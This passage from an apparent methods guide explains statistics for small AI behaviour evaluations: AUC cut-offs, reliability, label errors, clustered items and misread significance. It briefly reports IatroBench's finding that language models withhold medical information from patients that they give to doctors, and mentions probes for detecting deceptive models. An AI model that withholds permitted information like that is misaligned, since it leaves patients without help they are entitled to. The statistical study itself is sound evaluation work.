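Repeating the analysis at other cut-offs is still useful, as long as the paper reports all of them and keeps the original one as the main result. If the AUC is 0.80 at a cut-off that gives 8 high-outcome cases and 0.65 at one that gives 30, the forecasts may identify serious scenarios better than mild ones, or the difference may be due to chance. Since both figures come from the same 100 scenarios, a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios and recomputes both AUCs can show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. An AUC that is high at one cut-off but near 0.5 at those on either side probably reflects a few scenarios with outcomes close to that cut-off.

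### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Statistic | What mostly decides it in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Do scenarios with higher forecasts show more of the behaviour, over the whole range? | Rho or tau-b | The 22 middle scenarios against the 70 zeros |
| Do serious scenarios get higher forecasts than the rest? | AUC, cut-off at one half | The 8 high-outcome cases |
| Do the forecasts identify scenarios where the behaviour appears at all? | AUC, cut-off at one run | The 30 scenarios above zero |
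| Among scenarios that show the behaviour, do the forecasts tell frequent from occasional? | Rho or tau-b over those scenarios only | The order of the 30 |
| Do measured rates rise in a straight line with the forecasts? | Pearson's correlation | The 8, and any single extreme scenario |
| Are the forecasts close to the measured rates? | Mean absolute error and average bias | The 70 zeros |

Analysing whether the behaviour appears and how often it appears as two separate questions is often clearer than computing one correlation over all the scenarios. A model may correctly predict which kinds of scenario produce the behaviour but not how often they do. However, the second question applies only to the 30 scenarios in which the behaviour appeared, and with 30 scenarios the smallest detectable rho is about 0.52. The split between the 30 and the other 70 is also uncertain, because some scenarios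 with no occurrences in ten runs would show the behaviour in more runs.

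## Noisy outcomes and related items

The calculations so far treat the 100 scenarios in the invented study as exact, independent measurements. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a scenario's rate, and scenarios written from the same template tend to have similar outcomes. Both problems reduce the information the scenarios provide.

### Noise within an item

If a scenario elicits the behaviour 2% of the time, the probability that it won't appear in any of ten runs is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. The measured rate is then 0%, the same as for a scenario that never elicits the behaviour. In the other 18% of cases, the measured rate is at least five times the true rate, because ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

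Noise also moves scenarios across the cut-off. With a cut-off of five runs out of ten, a scenario with a true rate of 40% reaches it 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% falls short 17% of the time.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts. With three runs per prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes output least random, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. A small group of pairs produced most of the failures, and several of these failed all three times. Broadwater then ran the same prompts 20 to 100 times each, depending on the temperature. Many prompts that had looked safe now failed occasionally, and most estimates of the failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Among models with similar scores on the three-run test, failure rates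 on the longer test differed by up to a factor of two.

Broadwater concludes that short tests underestimate the probability of failure. They do underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of showing no failures in three runs. But if the runs are independent, short tests don't underestimate the average failure rate, because the expected share of failures is the same after three runs as after a hundred. They only make the estimate noisier. A few runs per prompt are therefore enough to estimate the average rate over many prompts, but researchers need more to find out which prompts are dangerous or whether a predictor can identify them.

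### Reliability and attenuation

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured outcomes that reflects true differences between items. The rest is noise from the particular runs. To calculate it in advance, a researcher needs some idea of how the true rates vary. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters, $a$ and $b$, can describe many rare behaviours. The true rates then have variance $ab/[(a+b)^2(a+b+1)]$, and $K$ runs per item add noise with an average variance of $ab/[(a+b)(a+b+1)K]$. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

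$$\text{reliability} = \frac{K}{K+a+b}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.8$, the average rate is 10% and most scenarios have rates close to zero. If 100 scenarios were drawn from this distribution and each was run ten times, on average 66 would show the behaviour in no runs, 27 in some but fewer than half, and 7 in at least half. These counts are close to the invented study's 70, 22 and 8. Since $a+b = 2$, reliability is $K/(K+2)$.

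Low reliability weakens correlations. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to one another, they don't change the covariance between predictor and outcome, but they do increase the standard deviations by which the covariance is divided. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula follows directly:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of predictor} \times \text{reliability of outcome}}$$

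The table applies it to a true correlation of 0.5 and a noiseless predictor. The last column gives the approximate number of items needed to detect the weakened correlation with 80% power, using the same formula for Pearson's correlation as before.

| Runs per item | Reliability of the measured rate | Observed correlation | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 92 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 42 |
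| 10 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 36 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 33 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 29 |

Going from one run to five makes a large difference, but there is hardly any further gain between ten and twenty. How to divide a fixed budget between runs and items also depends on the cost of each. If the predictor is noisy too, the correlation shrinks by a further factor. For example, forecasts with a reliability of 0.8 would reduce the correlation at ten runs from 0.46 to 0.41.

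These figures depend heavily on the assumed distribution. In Broadwater's short test, the average failure rate was 14.4%, but only 18.3% of prompt-model pairs failed at all, so those pairs failed in nearly 80% of their runs on average. A Beta distribution that fits both figures has $a+b$ of about 0.26, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.8 from a single run. Part of this reliability reflects differences between the four models, and temperature zero removes much of the randomness. Still, a behaviour that appears almost always on some prompts and almost never on others takes few runs to measure, whereas one that appears in 5% of runs on some prompts and 15% on others takes many.

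Researchers can also estimate reliability from their own data. In the invented study, the researcher could calculate each scenario's rate from the first five runs and again from the last five, then correlate the two sets. This correlation, $r$, estimates the reliability of a five-run rate, and $2r/(1+r)$ estimates that of a ten-run rate. An $r$ of 0.71 would give 0.83 for ten runs, as in the table. With so few high-outcome cases, one or two scenarios can change the estimate considerably.

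Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of what the correlation would be with unlimited runs. This correction is useful for comparing studies with different numbers of runs, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. The ends of the confidence interval must be divided by the same number, so an interval that included zero still includes it. If the reliability estimate is too low, the corrected correlation may exceed 1.

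The attenuation formula is exact only for Pearson's correlation, because ranks aren't true values plus independent errors. When behaviours are rare, noise also creates ties in the ranks. In the Beta example, Pearson's correlation between the true rates and the rates measured in ten runs is $\sqrt{0.83}$, or 0.91. Spearman's can't exceed 0.84, because about two thirds of the scenarios tie at zero even though their true rates differ. The formula can therefore understate the loss in a rank correlation. This loss may not matter, since much of it comes from failing to tell a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

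Miller advises against running a model at temperature zero to remove noise, unless that is the temperature of interest, because it changes what the evaluation measures. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The noise within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The effect would be worse for a rare behaviour, because a scenario that produces it in 40% of ordinary runs would never produce it at temperature zero.

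When a single token decides the outcome, such as a yes or no answer, a better method is to read the probability of that token directly. Miller points out that this removes the run-to-run noise completely. This method can't be used when the behaviour emerges over a long conversation or after written reasoning.

### Wrong labels and the AUC

For an AUC, noise in the outcome causes errors in the labels. If true rates follow the Beta distribution above, about 39% of the scenarios that reach the cut-off in ten runs have a true rate below one half, and about one in seven of those with a true rate of at least one half fail to reach it. In the invented study, perhaps three of the eight high-outcome cases would have reached the cut-off by chance. These errors depend on the true rate, since scenarios with a true rate of 40% reach the cut-off far more often than those with a true rate of 5%.

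To work out the effect on an AUC, it helps to describe each labelled group by its contents. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), a machine-learning paper, does this with two numbers: $\pi$, the share of true positives among the cases labelled positive, and $\pi'$, the share of true positives among those labelled negative. The AUC compares one case from each group. If both labels are right, the higher score belongs to the labelled positive with probability AUC, and if both are wrong, with probability 1 − AUC. If only one is wrong, both cases are really of the same kind and the probability is one half. Provided that the errors are unrelated to the predictor within each true group, averaging over these possibilities gives

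$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (\pi - \pi')(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Label errors of this kind pull every AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change which predictor is best. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive the version for labels that flip at random with probability $p$:

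$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{true}}(1-2p) + p$$

Their derivation assumes that positives and negatives are equally common, which is seldom true of rare behaviours. If a judge gets 5% of labels wrong, their formula lowers an AUC of 0.80 only to 0.77. But in 100 scenarios with a prevalence of 8%, the same judge correctly labels an average of 7.6 of the 8 high-outcome scenarios and wrongly adds 4.6 of the other 92. More than a third of the scenarios labelled high-outcome are then false positives, and these account for nearly all of the fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.69. Reading every transcript labelled as showing the behaviour is therefore worthwhile, and takes little time when there are few of them.

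Errors that depend on the item can do more damage, because they may favour one predictor over another or make an AUC too high. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined methods that use a model's uncertainty to predict which of its answers are wrong. Researchers test these methods on question-answering data sets, using an automatic score to judge whether each answer is correct. One such score, ROUGE-2, counts the pairs of neighbouring words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Widely used implementations give zero whenever either answer is a single word, so even a perfect one-word answer counts as wrong. Most reference answers in these data sets had only one or two words.

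The choice of labels alone changed the ranking of the methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the labelling function that made each method look best. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of the tests when they averaged over several judge models, and in 44.4% when they chose labels in its favour. The same change raised the figure for answer length, a crude predictor included for comparison, from 31.2% to 56.2%.

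A behaviour study has the same problem if a judge overrates long transcripts and the probe also gives them high scores. The two then agree for a reason unrelated to the behaviour, and more runs or scenarios only make the inflated AUC more precise. If the judge makes the same mistake about a scenario every time, repeating runs doesn't remove it, and a reliability estimate from split runs counts it as a true difference between scenarios.

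Averaging results from several judges reduces the error that differs between them, but not the error they share. In tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, the AUC varied with the choice of judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and averaging the AUCs from four judges roughly halved it. An error of 0.04 is small next to the standard error of 0.096 for 8 high-outcome cases, but it would be the main source of error in a study with several hundred such cases.

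### Items that share a source

Writing 100 scenarios from scratch is slow, so researchers often write a few templates and vary the names, the setting or the stakes. A template that brings out the behaviour once will probably do so in most of its variants. Such a group of items is a cluster, and statisticians measure the resemblance within clusters by the within-cluster correlation $r$, the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same cluster. Survey researchers have long used it to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a mean:

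$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of items per cluster. The formula follows because each item adds its own variance, plus a covariance of $r$ times that variance with each of the $m-1$ other items in its cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. This equals the full number of items when $r = 0$ and the number of clusters when $r = 1$.

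If the 100 scenarios are ten variants of each of ten templates and $r$ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The scenarios then give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the standard error of the 8% prevalence rises from 2.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

Repeated runs of one scenario also form a cluster, and their within-cluster correlation is the reliability of a single run. In the Beta example this correlation is 1/3, so ten runs per scenario have a design effect of 4, and the 1,000 runs estimate the average rate only as precisely as 250 independent runs would. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error half the correct size.

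After the data are in, the analyst can calculate a clustered standard error without estimating $r$. Miller recommends this for evaluations with grouped questions. In a simplified form, for items $i$ in clusters $c$ with scores $s_{i,c}$ and overall mean $\bar{s}$, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The analyst adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares each sum. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel if the items in a cluster are unrelated, but if the items are alike, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows.

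Miller applied the method to the results of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP has many questions about each passage, RACE-H has a few, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

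The values in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the design effect using the average cluster size. On DROP, the variance is 9.3 times what the ordinary formula gives, so the 9,622 questions provide only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

Clustering reduces precision even more when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each grade-school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu collected a small model's answers to 20 variants of each of 250 templates. He then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from this pool, varying the number of templates but keeping the mix of difficulty the same, and recorded how much the average score changed between draws.

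| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

All four designs use 100 problems, and the ordinary interval stays about 13.5 points wide in each. With ten templates, it misses the true score about half the time. The researcher couldn't tell this from the usual output, because the ordinary formula doesn't account for which problems share a template.

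The standard deviation rises by a factor of 3.5 from the first row to the last. Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for $r$ gives a design effect of 7.7 and a predicted factor of only 2.8. The observed factor is larger because each set of 100 templates used a large share of those available, so successive sets had many templates in common and their scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. This reduced variation also explains why the coverage in the first row is above 0.95. For a researcher whose ten templates represent a large population of possible ones, 2.8 is the right factor.

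With $r$ at 0.74, extra variants add very little precision. Going from five to ten per template doubles the number of problems but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Clusters can make scores noisier even when $r$ is small. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, using the public results of 129 systems. The median share of variance between repositories was 0.034. But when 40 tasks came from two repositories, in clusters of 20, the standard deviation of the score was 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random.

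A high $r$ doesn't prove that items resemble each other because of a common source. When Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty, $r$ was 0.40, and samples made up of whole groups varied far more than the ordinary formula predicts. The extra variation came from the changing mix of easy and hard problems. Once every sample had the same mix, ordinary intervals had coverage of 0.99. In a behaviour study, the researcher should therefore fix the mix of scenario types first and then measure how similar the variants of a template are within each type.

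### Clusters in a rank correlation or an AUC

The design effect above applies to a mean. For a correlation, what matters is whether the predictor and the outcome are both alike within clusters. If the two are unrelated, clustering multiplies the variance of their estimated correlation by roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\,r_x r_y$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the within-cluster correlations of the predictor and the outcome. For a rank correlation, the analyst calculates both from the ranks. With ten variants per template and both correlations at 0.3, the factor is only 1.8, against 3.7 for a mean. With a predictor that gives every variant of a template the same score, $r_x$ is 1 and the factor is again 3.7. A judge that reacts mainly to a template's topic comes close to this.

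For an AUC, the researcher also needs to know how many clusters the high-outcome cases come from. If the 8 cases each come from a different template, clustering may matter little. If they are all variants of one template, the study effectively has one high-outcome case, and the AUC shows only whether the predictor gives that template a high score.

The cluster bootstrap handles all these situations by resampling whole clusters. With ten templates, the analyst draws ten with replacement and keeps every scenario from each drawn template, along with its forecast and outcome. A template drawn twice contributes its scenarios twice. The analyst then calculates rho or the AUC on these data and continues as in the ordinary bootstrap.

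Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, had 4,147 records of single steps taken by three models acting as agents, but the steps came from only 96 tasks. They calculated intervals for AUCs by resampling tasks and keeping all the steps of each one together. To test whether a probe had a higher AUC than a simpler measure, they used a permutation test that swapped the two predictors' scores for whole tasks at a time, because swapping them for single steps would have treated related steps as independent.

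The cluster bootstrap needs a fair number of clusters, because it estimates the variation between clusters from those in the sample. In Qiu's experiment, its coverage fell to 0.85 with ten templates, which were split across three levels of difficulty, so each level had only three or four to resample. On SWE-bench, coverage was 0.82 with four repositories and 0.53 with two. With two clusters, half of all resamples are copies of the original data and the rest contain one cluster twice, so the bootstrap distribution has only three values. With one cluster, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width, and coverage was 0.00. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters.

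An AUC is undefined in any resample that contains no high-outcome cases. If all 8 high-outcome cases came from two of the ten templates, 11% of resamples would include neither template. Software that silently drops these resamples hides the most important fact about the study, that its result depends on two templates.

When clusters are few, the missing information must come from other data. Qiu used such data to estimate $r$ and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the model's average success rate, this brought coverage back to between 0.93 and 0.98 on the clustered GSM-Symbolic designs and to about 0.95 on SWE-bench. On GSM-Symbolic, he recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. On SWE-bench, the public results of three earlier systems worked nearly as well as those of ten. A team that runs the same behaviour scenarios on every new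 model can likewise estimate $r$ from earlier results, although $r$ can differ between models. Qiu tested the method on means, and it failed for a more complex score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates was only 0.76. The method would need a similar check before being used for an AUC.

### Choosing the unit of analysis

Sometimes the researcher can also choose which unit to score. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognise text from paywalled technical books. The model was shown a real paragraph with three paraphrases and asked which was the original, once for each of the 24 possible orders. The paragraph's score was the share of correct choices. A model trained on the books should do better on those published before its training data ended than on later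 ones, and the paper used an AUC to compare the two groups.

For GPT-4o and the paywalled text, they report the AUC in two ways:

| Unit | Number of units | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 8,997 | 0.64 | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Book | 24 | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.96 |

The AUC is higher for recognising a whole book than for recognising a single paragraph because a book's score is the average over many paragraphs, which removes most of the noise. Averaging over repeated runs does the same for a scenario's score.

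The narrow interval for paragraphs is misleading, though. All of a book's paragraphs have the same label, because the label depends on the book's publication date, and they share an author, a subject and a style. For the paywalled and free text together, Rosenblat and colleagues calculated the paragraph-level interval both ways, getting 0.62 to 0.65 when they resampled paragraphs and 0.504 to 0.750 when they resampled whole books. The second interval is about eight times as wide and barely excludes chance. Each book's score is well measured because there are thousands of paragraphs, but the comparison is still between 24 books.

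Only five of those books were published after the training data ended, so each makes up a fifth of the smaller class. Rosenblat and colleagues later discovered that draft chapters of two of the five had been online before that date, so the labels of both are doubtful. Leaving out one of these two raises the book-level AUC for all text from 0.79 to 0.86. They tested their main result, an AUC of 0.82 for the paywalled text, at the right level by shuffling the labels of whole books, and only 1.4% of shuffles gave an AUC that high. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o treats the older books differently, but the size of the difference is still very uncertain.

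The general rule is to resample at the level where the label was assigned or the treatment varied, and to go one level higher if those units were drawn in groups. If the system prompt determines whether a model has a motive to deceive, and each system prompt appears with 50 questions, the units to resample are the system prompts.

### Pooled data and differences between groups

Clustering makes an estimate less precise. When groups differ in their average scores, pooling them can also change what the estimate measures. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) give an example in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. They wanted to predict how hard a task would be for AI agents before running any, and they had results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. Earlier work had judged such predictions by an AUC, which compares the scores of successful attempts with those of failed ones. An attempt's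 score is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty.

They calculated this AUC for several sets of predictions, some of them deliberately useless:

| Predicted difficulty | AUC | Correct order for two tasks in the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the agents' actual results | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0% (all tied) |
| The same number for every task | 0.715 | 0% (all tied) |
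| The real difficulties in shuffled order | 0.610 | 50% |

Predicting the same difficulty for every task gives an AUC of 0.715, because the score includes the agent's ability and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Using each benchmark's average difficulty instead raises the AUC to 0.806 and gives a rank correlation of 0.52 with the tasks' difficulty, although these predictions can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. An AUC of 0.80 would normally look good, but in these pooled data it could be worse than the result of predicting difficulty from the benchmark alone.

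After Krsteski and Meyer standardised difficulty within each benchmark, their best predictor's rank correlation with difficulty was 0.40, or 0.23 on benchmarks it had not seen in training. These figures are less impressive, but they measure what someone choosing tasks for a benchmark needs to know.

Pooling transcripts from several models can make an AUC misleading, as it can a rank correlation, because the probe's scores may only reflect which model wrote each transcript. With 100 transcripts from each of 16 models, at most about 6% of the pairs in a pooled AUC compare two transcripts from the same model. A useful check is to calculate the AUC of a predictor that gives every transcript its model's average rate of the behaviour. If the probe's pooled AUC is no higher, it is not evidence that the probe detects the behaviour itself.

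The remedy is to compare items only within the same group, or stratum. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, show how much this can change a result. They asked language models to predict how well each of 793 English reading questions separates strong students from weak ones. The questions span four levels, from intermediate to very advanced, and those at easier levels separate students better on average. To get a correlation within levels, they ranked the predictions and the true values separately at each level, standardised the ranks, and pooled them. The result equals the average of the Spearman correlations at the four levels, weighted by the number of questions in each.

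| Model and prompt | Spearman's rho over all questions | Spearman's rho within levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 0.129 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.5, four examples | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | −0.140 | 0.053 |
| GPT-4.1, four examples | 0.176 | −0.012 |

Giving GPT-5.5 four worked examples doubled its overall correlation, but the correlation within levels fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly taught the model the usual range of values and how it changes from level to level. Pooling can also produce a misleading negative correlation, as it did for GPT-4.1 without examples. Several questions share each reading passage, so the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the 120 reading tasks. A study may need to deal with both strata and clusters, which are separate problems.

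To compute an AUC within strata, the analyst counts ordered pairs as before, but only those whose two items belong to the same stratum. This sometimes reduces precision only slightly. If the 100 scenarios in the invented study were of four equally common types and all 8 high-outcome cases belonged to one type, the analyst would compare those 8 with the 17 other scenarios of that type. That uses only 136 of the 736 pairs, but at an AUC of 0.8 the Hanley-McNeil standard error rises only from 0.096 to 0.104, because the number of high-outcome cases is the same. However, the result would apply only to that type, since the other three types contribute no pairs.

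Pooled statistics are still the right choice for some purposes. A developer who will apply one alarm threshold to every model's transcripts needs to know how the probe ranks transcripts across models as well as within them. But a researcher who claims that the probe detects deception should report the AUC within models.

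## What a small study's result does and does not show

Even when a small study uses the right statistic and unit of analysis, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from it. They may take a non-significant correlation to mean that there is no relation, a significant result to mean that the effect is large, or the best score in the study to mean that the predictor with that score is the best. Each inference depends on an assumption that often doesn't hold in small studies.

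### "No significant correlation, so no relation"

This inference is sound only if the study would very probably have detected any relation large enough to matter. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) reports a test that did not meet this condition. The benchmark measures whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Each of its 22 pairs of scenarios presents a clinical problem once as a patient's question and once as a physician's consultation. A scorer rates what each response leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4, and the gap is the score for the response to the patient minus the score for the response to the physician. Before the main data collection, Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they seemed to have had, and predicted that those with more would have larger gaps.

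| Model | Rank by safety training | Average gap | Rank by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 (least) | 0.38 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 | 1 (smallest) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.65 | 5 |

Rho is 0.10, with a one-sided P value of 0.475. With five models, only a rho of at least 0.9 could have been significant, so the test would probably have found no significant correlation even if the prediction were true. The result justifies only Gringras's conclusion that the data do not support the hypothesis and that the test had little power.

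A researcher can use the two one-sided tests procedure to show that a correlation is absent or too weak to matter. The researcher first sets two equivalence bounds, the weakest positive and negative correlations that would matter. One test checks whether the true correlation is below the upper bound, and the other checks whether it is above the lower bound. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true correlation lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses a full 5% in its own tail.

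Gringras used bounds of ±0.30. The 90% interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85 and the P value was 0.38, so this test was inconclusive too. The data neither show a relation nor rule out a strong one in either direction. A researcher should set the bounds before seeing the data. Gringras's summary of the preregistered tests gives a bound for another hypothesis but none for this one. The missing bound hardly matters here, because only bounds wider than ±0.85 would have produced a positive result.

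The sample size for an equivalence test follows from Fisher's transformation. If the true correlation is zero, the transformed estimate has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For 80% power, the transformed bound $z_\Delta$ must be 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors from zero. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side. Therefore

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.93}{z_\Delta}\right)^2$$

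| Equivalence bounds | Independent units for 80% power |
|---|---|
| ±0.30 | 93 |
| ±0.20 | 212 |
| ±0.10 | 854 |

In IatroBench, each unit is a model, and 93 comparable models would be hard to find. These figures also assume the most favourable case. If the true correlation were 0.1, which is still inside the bounds, 93 units would give only 62% power, and reaching 80% would take about 145 units.

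The invented study has 100 scenarios, so it could show equivalence within ±0.30 if its observed rho were between about −0.14 and 0.14. But after the cut at one half, a rho of 0.30 corresponds to an AUC of 0.82, so these bounds sound strict but would still allow a rather good predictor of the serious scenarios. To show that an AUC lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the researcher would need about 78 high-outcome cases, or 970 scenarios at this prevalence. With 8 such cases, even an observed AUC of exactly 0.5 would be inconclusive.

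Sometimes the data support a stronger claim than the non-significant P value does. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) examined users' complaints that newer OpenAI models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o. A judge model scored 70 conversations per model for empathy, from 1 to 10. The averages were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, with a P value of 0.115. The paper concludes that empathy "did not change", but it reports no equivalence test. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −0.13 to +0.33 for GPT-5-mini's average minus GPT-4o's. This interval is approximate because it treats the conversations as independent, although they are five runs of each of 14 scenarios. A large loss of empathy on this judge's scale is therefore unlikely. The interval does not show that empathy stayed the same, however, and within the eight mental-health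 scenarios the models differed significantly, with the newer ones scoring slightly higher.

### Why power calculated from the observed effect adds nothing

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate their study's power to detect the effect it observed. For an estimate with normal errors, this "observed power" is just the P value in another form. A two-sided P value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger P value gives less. Every non-significant study therefore seems to have had low power, even a huge study of a relation that doesn't exist. For IatroBench's rho of 0.10, observed power is about 7%, which reflects only that the estimate was close to zero relative to its standard error. The interval from −0.79 to 0.85 is much more informative.

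Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, agree with earlier critics that researchers use observed power to excuse non-significant findings, and that it is usually too high after a significant one. They still recommend calculating power after a study, provided that the effect size comes from an outside source, such as earlier research. The calculation then shows whether the design could have detected an effect of a plausible size, without relying on the study's own noisy estimate. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives the same advice.

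### "Significant despite a small sample, so the effect must be large"

In a small study, only extreme estimates can pass the significance threshold, so an estimate is less trustworthy once it has passed. A significant result therefore does not show that the effect is strong, even though a small study has little chance of detecting anything. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, calls this apparent lucky shot a statistical artefact.

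With 20 items, a rank correlation must be about 0.45 or more to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, every study that finds a significant positive correlation overstates it by at least half. About one study in four will find one, and those studies will report an average correlation of about 0.55. The other three quarters will report lower values, and the average over all the studies will be close to 0.3. The exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant results, so it is much smaller when a researcher would have reported the estimate whether or not it was significant.

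Gelman and Carlin define two quantities that describe the damage. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign. For normally distributed estimates, both depend only on power:

| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
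|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.1 | About one in a million |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.01% |
| 17% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 0.3 | 8 | 20% |

Exaggeration is common, but wrong signs are rare unless power is extremely low. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) finds that sign errors become negligible above about 30% power.

The last row is close to Gelman and Carlin's main example, a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of at least 6.5 points could be significant. Earlier research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Nearly 3,000 people were therefore far too few to detect it, though a sample of 20 can be enough for a very strong effect. Median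 power was also low, at 13%, in the clinical trials studied by *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by an average factor of 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that both errors also grow as test sets shrink in comparisons of language-processing models.

Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022) calculate both errors for Pearson correlations in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, and the same reasoning applies to AUCs. In the invented study, an AUC must reach 0.71 to be significant. If the true AUC is 0.6, only about 16% of such studies will reach significance, and those that do will have an average AUC of about 0.77, which would make the predictor's advantage over chance look nearly three times as large as it is.

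When samples are tiny, only effects close to the maximum may be able to reach significance. Keeman and Keeman also compared models within single scenarios, with five runs per model. Several of these comparisons were significant with a Cliff's delta of 1.00 or −1.00, meaning every run of one model scored higher than every run of the other. (Cliff's delta is 2 × AUC − 1.) With five runs per model and a correction for three pairs of models, a delta between −0.92 and 0.92 can't be significant. The true differences may be as large as they look, but a moderate difference would either have gone undetected or have looked much larger than it was.

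Exaggerated estimates also make a finding look more repeatable than it is, a problem described in *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017). A researcher who took 0.55 as the true correlation would expect a repeat study with 20 items to have about a 70% chance of a significant result, but the real chance is about 25%.

Not everyone thinks researchers should report these two errors. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, defends an article he co-wrote, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which argues that they help neither with designing studies nor with interpreting them. Both depend on an assumed true effect, so a sceptic can always assume a tiny one and call any finding exaggerated. The article also points out that the exaggeration ratio is an average over many hypothetical studies. Some researchers have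 mistakenly divided their own estimate by this ratio to get a "corrected" effect, but a single estimate may be exaggerated by much more or much less. The article recommends reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant.

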